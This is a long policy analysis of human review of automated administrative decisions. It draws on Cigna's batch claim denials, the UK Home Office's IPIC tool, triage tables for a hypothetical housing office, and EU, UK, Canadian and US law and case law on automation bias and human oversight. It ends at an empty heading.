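Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. No amount of care or training would have let them review a claim in 1.2 seconds. Even five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to keep more than 100 doctors busy for the two months if they worked the same annual hours as the housing official.

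Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and that describing it as a way to reject claims unexamined was "incorrect", but it declined to give details. It added that the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of them. The reporters could not establish how many claims the system approved. According to The Hospitalist, two Cigna members later sued the company in California, arguing that it had failed to review claims thoroughly and fairly as state rules require.

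Former executives told ProPublica that rejecting a claim in the ordinary way, with review by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that doing so would let it deny 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A proper review of each claim would have used up that saving. The cost of human review had protected patients with small claims until denials came to cost almost nothing.

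### A Home Office tool that makes agreement easier

Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends what officials should do next about particular migrants. Privacy International, the campaign group that published *Automating the hostile environment*, spent a year trying to obtain documents about the tool under freedom of information law. IPIC's training materials mention recommendations on deportation, bail conditions and the scheme for EU citizens living in Britain.

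Officials can accept or reject each recommendation, but they have to explain their decision only if they reject it. They also have more time to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that officials facing targets and backlogs will approve recommendations because it is less work.

The Home Office's answer, reported in a decision notice from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, is that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff consider each one, and that "there are no targets on levels of accept and rejects". That doesn't meet the objection, because a target for the total number of cases would also encourage staff to accept recommendations. Suppose that accepting one takes two minutes and rejecting one takes seven, including the explanation. In a six-hour day, an official who accepts every recommendation finishes 180 cases, while one who rejects a fifth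 of them finishes 120 and would look slow to her manager.

This argument is based on the tool's design. Figures on how often officials reject recommendations, and whether the busiest teams reject the fewest, would make it much stronger. *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the Open Rights Group (Chiusi, October 2026), still described the tool as opaque.

Hiding the recommendation would remove the accept button, but one decision could still take more effort than the other. If a refusal takes more writing than a grant, as it does at Canada's refugee board, a rushed official has a motive to grant. The city could ask for two sentences of reasons for either decision.

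### Limits on pace

The simplest protection is a daily cap on the files each official reviews. If each file takes 45 minutes, an official with six hours a day for cases can review eight. A cap keeps managers from solving a staff shortage by raising the quota, but claimants will wait longer unless the city hires more people or sends fewer files to review.

A minimum time per file would have made Cigna's batches impossible. But an official can meet the minimum without reading anything, by leaving the file open on the screen while doing something else. Some files also take only five minutes, so a high minimum wastes time that a difficult file needs. I expect a low minimum of a few minutes, together with a check that the official has opened every document, to catch the worst abuses without wasting much time. These checks wouldn't show whether she read the documents carefully.

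Neither limit decides what should happen to the files that nobody has time to review.

### When there are more refusals than time

Suppose the city has one official and 3,100 refusals, with no decoys. She can carefully review 1,860 of them, or 60%, in a year. The table compares the city's options, using her usual error rate of 15% for careful reviews and a hypothetical 25% if she rushes through all 3,100 files at 27 minutes each.

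| What the city does | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires enough officials to review every refusal carefully | 105 | 960 | 1,065 |
| Has one official rush through every refusal | 175 | 1,200 | 1,375 |
| Reviews a random 60% and lets the other refusals stand | 343 | 816 | 1,159 |
| Reviews the 60% most likely to be wrong and lets the others stand | 194 | 790 | 984 |
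| Reviews a random 60% and grants the rest | 63 | 1,776 | 1,839 |

Rushing through all the reviews produces more total errors than no review at all (1,300), but it leaves fewer wrongful refusals than a careful review of a random 60%, because every claimant gets a second chance. This result depends on review being blind and on haste causing mistakes equally in both directions. If haste mainly makes the official overlook evidence such as the employer's letter, more of her mistakes will be wrongful refusals.

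If the city grants the files that nobody can review, it can't refuse anyone without a human decision, and refusals stop when the queue is full. This protects claimants best and restores something like the old incentive at Cigna, where the insurer had to pay a claim if it didn't want to pay for a review. It also gives the city a strong financial reason to hire officials. However, it leads to 960 additional wrongful grants, and more if people learn when the queue is full and apply then. A milder version pays claimants provisionally until an official reaches their files. In bail cases a full queue would mean release, so a court would need to reserve judges' time for the most serious charges.

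The fourth row assumes that the city can rank refusals by their chance of being wrong, and that the top 60% contain 85% of the mistakes. Total errors are then lower than with full review, because the official never sees many of the sound refusals she might have overturned. But 105 wrongly refused claimants get no review, and the man with the redundancy payment could easily be one of them, just as he could if the city reviewed only low-confidence cases.

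The ranking also has to be trained on officials' decisions, which exist only for the files they review. If officials never open the low-ranked refusals, nobody will discover if the ranking is wrong about them. The city should therefore keep some of the officials' time for refusals chosen at random.

### Matching files to officials

A city with several officials could also assign each file to the official who handles that type best, up to a limit for each person. Suppose one official errs on 10% of claims from self-employed people and a colleague on 25%, while both err on 15% of pensioners' claims. With 500 claims of each type and a limit of 500 files each, splitting both types evenly produces about 163 errors. Giving the first official all the self-employed claims and the colleague all the pensioners' claims produces 125, with no extra hours. Alves and colleagues (2024) developed such a method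 for fraud detection and found that it reduced the cost of mistakes, though they tested it with simulated analysts.

It is hard to find out which officials are good at which kinds of file. Angelova and colleagues generally couldn't identify the better bail judges, even though cases were assigned almost at random. A city that matches files to officials gives up that near-random assignment. The first official may also get worse at self-employed claims after a year of reading nothing else.

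### Looking again at unusual decisions

*Machines Finding Injustice* (Laqueur and Copus, 2020) proposes a different use of prediction. Its algorithm learns from a court's past decisions and estimates how likely the court's judges would be to rule in a person's favour. It leaves out factors that shouldn't matter, such as which judge heard the case, the time of day and whether the judge's football team had won. The prediction therefore approximates what the judges would decide collectively if each voted on the case many times.

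The gap between the prediction and the decision is the decision's estimated "degree of error". If the model gives an asylum claim a 95% chance of success and the judge grants it, the gap is 0.05. If the judge denies it, the gap is 0.95, and the case goes to the top of the list for a second review. A case on which judges would split evenly falls in the middle of the list, whatever the result.

This avoids the problem of hidden outcomes in bail research, because every case has a recorded decision. It also works in areas such as contract or disability law, where no later event shows who was right. But it defines an error as a decision that most judges would reject. If nearly all of the officials distrust young men, an unfair refusal of a young man will count as normal and a fair decision as an error. Laqueur and Copus accept this limit. They aim to help a court apply its own idea of justice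 consistently, and they expect the model to change as judges' views do.

Everyone in their scheme has already had a decision from a human. If the city used the method to choose which of the program's refusals to review, the people at the bottom of the list would get only the program's decision. The method fits better after an official has reviewed every refusal. In the housing example, the official reviews all 3,100 refusals and confirms 2,145 of them, including 105 that are wrong. Having a colleague review the 200 most unusual confirmations would take 150 hours, about a tenth of a full-time post. If those 200 included 40 of the wrongful refusals, a colleague who errs independently 15% of the time would correct 34 of them and wrongly grant 24 other claims. The city should mix these files with ordinary ones, as it does with the program's refusals.

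### Waiting for people to complain

An agency can also stay within its capacity by reviewing only the decisions that people challenge. Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial, so 300,000 denials would bring 15,000 appeals. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, described the insurer's reasoning to ProPublica: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?"

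In theory, complaints are a good way to select cases for review, because people know things about their cases that the agency doesn't. Laqueur and Copus explain that fees, paperwork and delay are supposed to discourage people who expect to lose. But a $100 fee deters a poor person with a strong case more than a rich person with a weak one. Courts also set their fees too low to filter appeals, and then rely on staff to pick out the promising ones quickly, which brings back the problem of hurried review. Laqueur and Copus suggest raising the fee as the estimated degree of error falls. People whose refusals look unusual would then pay little to appeal, but the man with the redundancy payment would pay the most, because his refusal looks ordinary.

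Lawyers widen the gap. They know that a refusal can be challenged and when the deadline falls, so their clients appeal more often. They also know which document will settle the question, so more of those appeals succeed. Suppose that 100 of the 700 wrongly refused housing claimants have a lawyer or adviser, and that 80% of them appeal and 85% of those appeals succeed. Suppose also that 10% of the other 600 appeal and 70% of those appeals succeed.

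| | Wrongly refused | Appeal | Get the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a lawyer or adviser | 100 | 80 | 68 |
| Without one | 600 | 60 | 42 |

People in the first group have a 68% chance of getting the benefit they deserve, and people in the second have a 7% chance, although the program treated both groups alike. Hardly anyone with a small claim will have a lawyer, because a lawyer would cost more than the claim is worth.

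Nick van Terheyden, the patient whose case opens ProPublica's article, had a different advantage because he is a physician and could see what was wrong with Cigna's reasoning. He still needed two appeals after the company refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. On the first appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. On the second, an independent reviewer decided in his favour, seven months after the test.

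The quality of the review matters as much as access to it. Britain replaced many immigration tribunal appeals with reviews inside the Home Office. Ten years later, *An inspection of administrative reviews*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, found the system "a long way from working in the way that was intended".

Relying on complaints also distorts what an agency learns about its program. In the table, 140 of the 700 wrongly refused claimants appeal, and more than half of those appeals come from the one in seven claimants who have help. If the city corrects the program using successful appeals, it will first fix the mistakes that affect people with advisers, and may assume that the other 560 were rightly refused because they didn't appeal.

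## What the law requires of a human reviewer

Data protection rules in the EU and Britain mostly entitle people to human review on request, so an agency that reviews refusals only when someone complains may leave hundreds of mistakes in place and still be within the law. Some other laws require human review in every case, and others only where a decision could do serious harm. These laws also differ in how much power the reviewer must have.

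| Law | Position in December 2026 | When a human is required | What the human must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | In force, with amendments under negotiation | For significant decisions, unless an exception applies; under the contract and consent exceptions, on request | Change the decision |
| EU: AI Act, Article 14 | Postponed for courts and benefits offices | Whenever an organisation uses a high-risk system | Disregard, override or reverse the output |
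| UK: Articles 22A–22D of the UK GDPR | In force since February 2026 | On request | Intervene when someone contests the decision |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | In force for federal departments | For the final decision, if the impact is high or very high | Make the final decision |
| California: privacy regulations | Duties start in January 2027 | On appeal, if a company offers this instead of an opt-out | Overturn the decision |

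None of these laws requires blind review or limits how many cases a reviewer handles in a day. The AI Act comes closest to requiring an independent second opinion, in its rule on systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though both know what the system found. The Act also entitles the people who oversee a system to "necessary support". A reviewer could argue that this includes enough time for each case, but the Act doesn't mention time.

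### When a decision counts as automated

The GDPR restricts significant decisions based *solely* on automated processing. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that, under EU regulators' 2017 guidelines, an official's signature on every score does not exempt a decision from this rule. Under the guidelines, a reviewer should also have the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data.

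In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU applied the rule to a step before the final decision. A lender had refused a loan to a woman with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it cited trade secrets and declined to explain in detail. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. If the court had accepted that argument, nobody would have owed her an explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the number. The court held that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

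The ruling partly answers Binns and Veale's worry that the law would not cover automated steps early in a process. It also creates a risk for a city whose officials see the program's answer. If they confirm nearly every refusal, the program's refusal may count as the decision, even if an official signs the letter. The court set no percentage, so it is unclear whether the same would apply to an official who adopts 60% of refusals. Blind review avoids this question because officials can't draw on an answer they haven't seen.

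People affected by an automated decision can also demand an explanation. In a case decided in February 2025, a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. According to Rijo's summary of the ruling, the company responsible for the check must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it claims this would reveal a trade secret, an authority or court decides what to disclose.

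Article 22 guarantees the right to human intervention when a decision rests on a contract or on consent. When legislation authorises the decision, that legislation must include "suitable measures" to protect people, but the article doesn't list human intervention among them. A city or other public agency that relies on a statute, which is a safer legal basis than consent, therefore needs the statute to spell out the review. Otherwise a later administration could drop the review to save money.

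### Proposed changes to Article 22, and the new British rule

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The current text gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with exceptions. The campaign network European Digital Rights objected in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the proposal would replace a prohibition with a conditional permission. The proposal would also let a company call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

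The member states resisted the first change more than the second. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the states' early compromise did not change the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's May 2026 draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the right to human intervention under the contract and consent exceptions. But in its recitals the Council accepted the Commission's point about necessity, and added that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

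The member states agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026, although Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Its wording on Article 22 may differ from the May draft's, and neither text is law. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, explains that negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("more AI training, less data protection"), expects Parliament's position in February 2027.

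The dispute over necessity matters most to lenders and insurers. Under the change, they could automate a refusal without showing that human staff would be too slow or too expensive. The change would barely affect a housing office, because it doesn't decide benefit claims under a contract.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make significant decisions automatically for any lawful purpose, though strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", a phrase the government can define further by regulation.

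People have to request this review, and those who most need it may never do so, as e-Court's low response rate suggests. The Act allows agencies to review every refusal without a request but does not require them to.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses the problem through rules on how systems are designed. The systems it classes as high-risk include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, and those that courts use to research facts and law or to apply the law to a case. Systems for purely administrative court tasks, such as anonymising judgments, are not included.

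Under Article 14 of the Act, a high-risk system must allow the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. It must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which legislation rarely mentions by name. But awareness is a weak remedy. In the experiment on the *Loomis* warning, telling people about a machine's limits didn't change their bail decisions.

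These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a regulation that amended the Act this summer delayed some of its requirements, according to *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the European research project ALFIE. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, writes that the new deadlines entered into force in July. For the group of systems that includes those used in courts and for benefits, the new start date is 2 December 2027 in the compromise text reported in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, systems that public authorities already use can have until August 2030 to comply. The amendment also relaxed the general duty to train staff. Employers must support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.

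The Act's recitals state that AI may support judges, but the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". Read strictly, this would prevent courts from letting an algorithm make the first decision unless a judge looked at every case, including those decided favourably. But recitals guide interpretation and create no duties of their own. The Act also covers only AI, not software that merely carries out rules written by people, so it probably doesn't apply to Estonia's payment order system. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to both kinds of software, since a person who is refused needs a human just as much whether the refusal came from a simple formula or a neural network.

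### Canada and the American states

Canada's federal government requires more human involvement when a decision could do more harm. The questionnaire that its immigration department filled in for the work permit tools comes from the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied since 2019. The answers place each system on one of four levels. The program may decide alone at the lower two levels, but a human must make the final decision at the upper two, where the effects are serious and hard to reverse.

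This rule takes less work than reviewing every refusal, but it relies on the department's own assessment of the harm. Das and colleagues found that the official rating of the visa system's effects differed greatly from what applicants described. The directive also allows systems at the lower levels to refuse people automatically, so the immigration department's policy that software never refuses a visa is stricter than the directive requires at those levels.

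American states have concentrated on private companies. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which the legislature has been reworking since, let people appeal an adverse decision, with human review "if technically feasible". That condition is odd, because the review is done by a person. Under California's new privacy regulations, a company doesn't have to let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as loans, housing and jobs if it lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

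The closest legal match to the city's routing rule is in health insurance. Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from letting AI deny, delay or reduce care as medically unnecessary. Only a licensed clinician can make that decision, though approvals don't need one. A 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment. Cigna's 1.2-second reviews almost certainly would not have met that standard. But neither state set a maximum workload, so an insurer can appear to comply by putting a doctor's name on each file. A regulator would need the time records to find out what the doctor did.

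### Review without power

A human's presence isn't enough, as Australia's new home care programme for older people showed. Under the programme, introduced in November 2025, an assessor interviews each person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, worth roughly A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year, and the assessors could not override its decision.

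Suppose a woman with early dementia tells the assessor that she cooks for herself every day, but the assessor notices spoiled food in the kitchen and burn marks on the stove. If the questionnaire has no place for these facts, the assessor can see that the result is wrong but has no legitimate way to correct it. She could help only by changing the answers until the algorithm produced a higher level. This would be a disguised override, available only to people whose assessor is willing to bend the rules, and it would corrupt the data that the government needs to improve the tool. The woman could ask the department to reconsider, but only if she noticed that something had gone wrong.

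A trained person took part in each of these cases, but only before the decision. An agency could truthfully report that humans conducted all its assessments, but the classification would probably still count as solely automated under the EU's rules. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, someone would need the power to reverse it.

Favourable decisions can also lack legal effect when no human has made them. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to let him settle his debt without paying most of the interest. The tax office later explained that an officer had entered some data and never considered what the letter said. The majority held that the letter wasn't a decision because no officer had gone through a mental process and reached a conclusion, so the taxpayer still owed the interest.

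In the housing example, 6,900 people receive a grant that no official has considered. If the courts followed *Pintarich*, the city could later deny that it had granted those claims. A statute can prevent this by treating the program's decisions as the agency's own, as Australia's migration law does. An agency that wants the savings from automatic grants should have to honour those grants.

### How courts treat decisions that rely on algorithms

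Courts have mostly asked whether a human made the decision and whether the result can be justified, and less often how much the human relied on the machine. Eric Loomis received six years in prison in Wisconsin after a COMPAS report rated him a high risk. He argued that he couldn't check a secret formula, that the score described groups and not him, and that it took his gender into account. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016. It required written warnings and forbade judges to let the score determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must also name other factors that independently support the sentence.

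A judge can easily satisfy that last requirement after the fact. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and he may well have believed it. Participants in the COMPAS anchoring experiment would probably have said the same, although the altered scores had clearly swayed them. A judge who had recorded a sentence before opening the report could have shown that the score made no difference.

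Canada's Federal Court went further in *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023). An immigration officer had refused a work permit to an Iranian businessman who wanted to start an elevator company in Canada. The businessman objected to the officer's use of Chinook, a spreadsheet tool the immigration department uses to process applications in bulk. The court replied that an officer had made the decision, and that it would uphold a reasonable decision and set aside an unreasonable one "whether or not artificial intelligence was used".

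The approach is practical because a court can examine an official's reasons but can't observe her thinking. However, it misses the typical effect of automation bias, which is to make an official accept a wrong answer that looks sensible. Refusing the man with the redundancy payment would have looked reasonable to anyone who knew about the March deposit but not the employer's letter. Software that drafts reasons makes the problem worse, since an official can then give good reasons for a decision she barely considered.

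In *Phillips v. Parlade*, decided in August 2026, a man sued a Nevada state judge, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI to decide his case and so had not performed a judicial act. The federal court held that she was immune from the lawsuit because issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function", as quoted in Reason magazine. The result is unsurprising, since immunity protects judges from pressure by disappointed litigants. The court didn't decide whether the allegation was true or whether such conduct would be proper. The man could still appeal or file a disciplinary complaint, but an appeal court, like the Canadian one, may look only at whether the ruling is sound.

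England relies on judges to govern themselves. The judiciary's guidance makes judges personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name, but doesn't generally oblige them to describe their preparatory work. In 2025 a tax tribunal judge, Christopher McNall, voluntarily disclosed that he had used an AI tool to summarise the documents for a procedural ruling. He had checked the summaries and took responsibility for the decision.

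The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in October 2026, is addressed to the senior judges and officials who choose and test AI tools. It commits them to adopting AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making", with strict safeguards and robust testing. Letting an algorithm make the first decision on a disputed claim would be hard to reconcile with that commitment. But the online court already lets an algorithm set instalments for people who admit a debt, and a judge is involved only on request. Whether an algorithm supports or replaces a judge therefore seems to depend on how much judgment the task needs.

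### Challenging automation bias through judicial review

In English law, a person refused by a public body can ask a court for judicial review, which examines whether the body acted lawfully, not whether it made the best decision. Tatiana Kazim and Joe Tomlinson argue in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* that the existing principles can, without new legislation, deal with officials who defer to machines.

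Several old rules seem to apply. If parliament gives an official a decision to make, she can't hand it to someone else. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused permission for a quarry because his policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister dropped his objection. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. An official who always confirms the program's refusals hands over her decision in much the same way. She may also have *fettered her discretion*, which means applying a policy so rigidly that she won't listen to anything new. And if she never opened the employer's letter, she failed to consider relevant evidence.

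It is hard to prove that an official failed to consider a case properly, because automation bias is largely unconscious and she can honestly testify that she considered everything. A claimant could ask for figures on how often officials confirm refusals, but a high rate may only mean that the program is usually right. In the housing example, an official who decides independently confirms 69% of the refusals. One who adopts 60% of them without thinking, and judges the rest herself, confirms 88%. The 88% is suspicious only to someone who knows the 69%, and an agency that has never tried blind review won't have that figure. Even with both figures, the claimant could show only a pattern, not what happened in a particular file.

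English courts must also normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the unlawful conduct. About 83% of the refusals confirmed by the deferential official are correct, so many claimants could prove that she hadn't done her job and still lose. Those who win usually get a new decision from the same agency, which may use the same program again.

Judicial review therefore works better against a system than against a single refusal. A claimant can challenge training materials that tell staff to follow the program, or a design like the Home Office's, in which officials must explain rejecting the program's recommendation but not accepting it. The claimant can prove the case from documents, without guessing what an official was thinking.

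### A right to a good machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers four possible justifications for a general right to a human decision: that humans are more accurate, that people have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, that machines reason badly or ignore individual differences, and that automation harms society more widely. He finds that none of them supports such a right. Humans also make mistakes, hide their reasons and rely on stereotypes. He would limit machines to tasks for which prediction is technically suitable, and for those tasks give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

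In statistics, a program is *calibrated* if its probabilities match what happens. Let $Y = 1$ mean that a claimant is ineligible and let $\widehat{p}$ be the program's estimate. Calibration requires

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \widehat{p} = p) = p$$

for every value of $p$ that the program gives. Of the claimants it rates 30% likely to be ineligible, 30% should be. Taken alone, this is a weak standard. A program that gave all 10,000 housing claimants a 30% rating would be perfectly calibrated, because 3,000 of them are ineligible, but it couldn't tell one claimant from another. Huq has more in mind than this, since he expects the right to cover due process, privacy and discrimination as well.

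Even a useful, calibrated program can fail someone with unusual evidence. Suppose 100 claimants each have one large deposit. For 80 of them it counts as income, but the other 20 have letters proving it was a redundancy payment. A program that can't read the letters will correctly rate each claimant as 80% likely to be ineligible and refuse them all. The group gets the calibrated decisions Huq promised, but 20 people are refused because no one read the letters that would have settled their claims.

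Huq could reply that they needed a better program, and this reply has become stronger since 2020 because language models can read letters. The case for human review increasingly has to rest on something other than evidence that a program misses.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offer one such basis in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be liable to be judged. A program can't meet this condition because, unlike a judge who imprisons someone, it can never be put on trial. The argument is serious for sentencing but weaker for housing claims, where most people would probably prefer a correct decision from a machine to a mistaken one from an official who might someday make a similar claim.

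A right to a well-calibrated program is harder to enforce than a right to a human reviewer. A claimant can get a human reviewer on her own, by asking for one. To show that a program is badly calibrated, she needs the agency's data on thousands of other people's claims and a statistician to analyze it. In bail cases, some of the necessary data doesn't exist, because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. Claimants will therefore need a regulator or a public interest group to help enforce the right.

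But a right to human review can also fail to protect people. Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms seem safer than they are. Green would require agencies to show that a proposed form of oversight works before they use the algorithm. Both he and Huq want the law to consider how well a decision process performs, and Green would include the performance of the human reviewers.

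### Can a blind reviewer meet these duties?

Blind review seems to conflict with laws that call for reviewers who understand the algorithm. Article 14 of the AI Act refers to people who can interpret a system's output and decide to disregard it, but an official who never sees the output can't interpret it. The Canadian directive requires training that enables staff to review, explain and oversee the system.

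Most of the conflict disappears if the city divides the work. The official who decides the claim learns how the program works in general, including that it doesn't read letters, but not its result in the case. A supervisor sees all the program's results, compares them with the officials' decisions and can switch the program off. The AI Act allows an organisation to assign oversight to several people, so one person doesn't need every ability on the list. The official's decision would automatically replace the program's refusal, which gives her more power than an override button she might hesitate to press. No court has ruled on this reading.

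California's definition is harder to satisfy. Under its regulations, a decision has human involvement only if a person knows how to interpret the program's output, reviews that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Read literally, this excludes an official who studied the file for 45 minutes without seeing the output, but might include one who glanced at the output and agreed. Companies covered by the rules could comply by using decide-first review, but the output could then influence the reviewer. The regulator could fix this by accepting a decision that a person has made independently on the full evidence. The EU guidelines' phrase "all the relevant data" is easier to reconcile with blind review, because the relevant data are the bank statements and the letter, and the program's refusal is only a conclusion drawn from some of them.

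Duties to give reasons favour blind review, because an official who has not seen the algorithm's output can explain a refusal only from the evidence. The Wisconsin court wanted this kind of explanation when it asked for factors that independently support a sentence.

Article 86 of the AI Act will give people harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system's output the right to an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The official can't describe that role in a particular case, but the city can explain that a program checked the claim first and could only have granted it, and that an official who didn't know the program's answer then decided it. To make that explanation credible, the city should log what was on the official's screen when she decided. If a claimant later alleges that she followed the machine, the city could use the log to settle the question,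 which courts have found hard to do from an official's reasons.

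## Testing whether the review corrects errors

A log can show that the official decided without seeing the program's answer, but not that she decided correctly. Public confidence in the process isn't evidence of correct decisions either, because people seem to find a human reviewer reassuring even when the reviewer does very little.

### Why a brief review looks fair

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people how fair they found decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Some read about a human decision-maker, some about an algorithm, and some about a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say. The researchers also varied whether the human's review was thorough or brief, as Hermstrüwer (2026) explains in a talk. Participants considered the algorithm less fair than the human. Adding a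 human reviewer closed this gap in the sample as a whole, even when the review was brief.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) had already found that people consider a legal procedure less fair when an algorithm decides instead of a human judge. In its first study, 1,710 Americans read about a man who loses a dispute over a $2,500 camera, is denied bail or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. They rated the procedure 0.47 points less fair on a seven-point scale when an algorithm decided. In a second study, 5,086 people read only the bail story, and the gap was 0.58 points. Giving the man a hearing raised fairness ratings by about 0.3 points, and so did making the decision easy to understand. An algorithmic decision with both features was therefore rated about as fair as a human judge's decision with neither.

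In those earlier studies, beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than whether the man had a chance to speak. The 2026 result is therefore puzzling, since a brief review is not thorough. Perhaps participants assumed that any judge would notice a serious mistake.

Human review closed the whole gap among white and conservative participants but only part of it among Black liberals. Langenbach (2025), who describes only the first experiment, instead reports that the gap persisted among Black participants but was smaller than among white participants. The differences between groups are therefore less certain than the main result.

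Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal review makes a faulty algorithm look legitimate. A city could apparently win the public's trust by having one official approve the algorithm's decisions without checking them. Other evidence on this is mixed. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found much the same pattern with 264 participants. But *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which the ability to contest a decision made it seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. Most participants in these studies were also judging a stranger's case, and a claimant who has just lost their rent money may examine the process more closely.

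### Should an agency have to prove that review works?

Lawmakers may find human review just as reassuring. Green argues that human oversight policies let an agency introduce an algorithm it doesn't trust by promising that someone will check it. He thinks the agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overrides.

The promise also shifts blame from the people who choose a system to the people who use it. After a false match by Detroit's facial recognition system led police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers may well have been sloppy, but the department's leaders had chosen the system.

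Green would require agencies to prove publicly, in advance, that the algorithm suits the task and that the review works. Researchers would test the review first on lay people, which is quick and cheap, and then on the officials who will do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring its reviewers afterwards. Walter's (2023) policy brief on the AI Act similarly recommends relying on human overseers only where evidence shows that they prevent harm. An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the Act should require such tests.

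Child protection offers two counterexamples to Green's pessimism. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse to investigate, with help from a risk score between 1 and 20. A software fault made the system display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Most of the errors were small, and the workers could hear the caller and look up the family's records. A wrong score was one that differed from what the model should have calculated, so the study doesn't prove that the workers' decisions protected more children.

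The second example does measure harm to children. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in an American county where teams of about five social workers choose which families to investigate. The teams could consult a risk score for some families but not for others. When they had the score, 21% fewer children later went to hospital with injuries, although the number of investigations stayed the same. The teams didn't simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm alone would have done worse, but legal and practical constraints prevented them from testing this directly.

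Both studies weaken the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but not Green's demand for evidence, since we know these workers coped well only because researchers checked. Laboratory results are a poor substitute for checking real workers, because, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks and indirect measures. That is a reason to doubt both the discouraging results and any encouraging ones an agency might get from volunteers.

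Requiring proof only from new systems also favours old ones, which may never have been tested. In the housing example, officials working alone make 1,500 errors, but only 1,065 errors occur when the program decides first and an official reviews the refusals. A city that waited years for perfect evidence would keep making the 435 extra errors. Instead, it could run the program in the background for a few months while officials still decide every claim. The city would learn how often the program and the officials err, without making any claimant depend on an untested process.

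Part of Green's criticism doesn't apply to blind review. He argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own, and a blind reviewer only has to make her own. But the city's managers could still use her as an excuse not to fix the program, so the city needs to measure her work as well as the program's.

### What the usual measures miss

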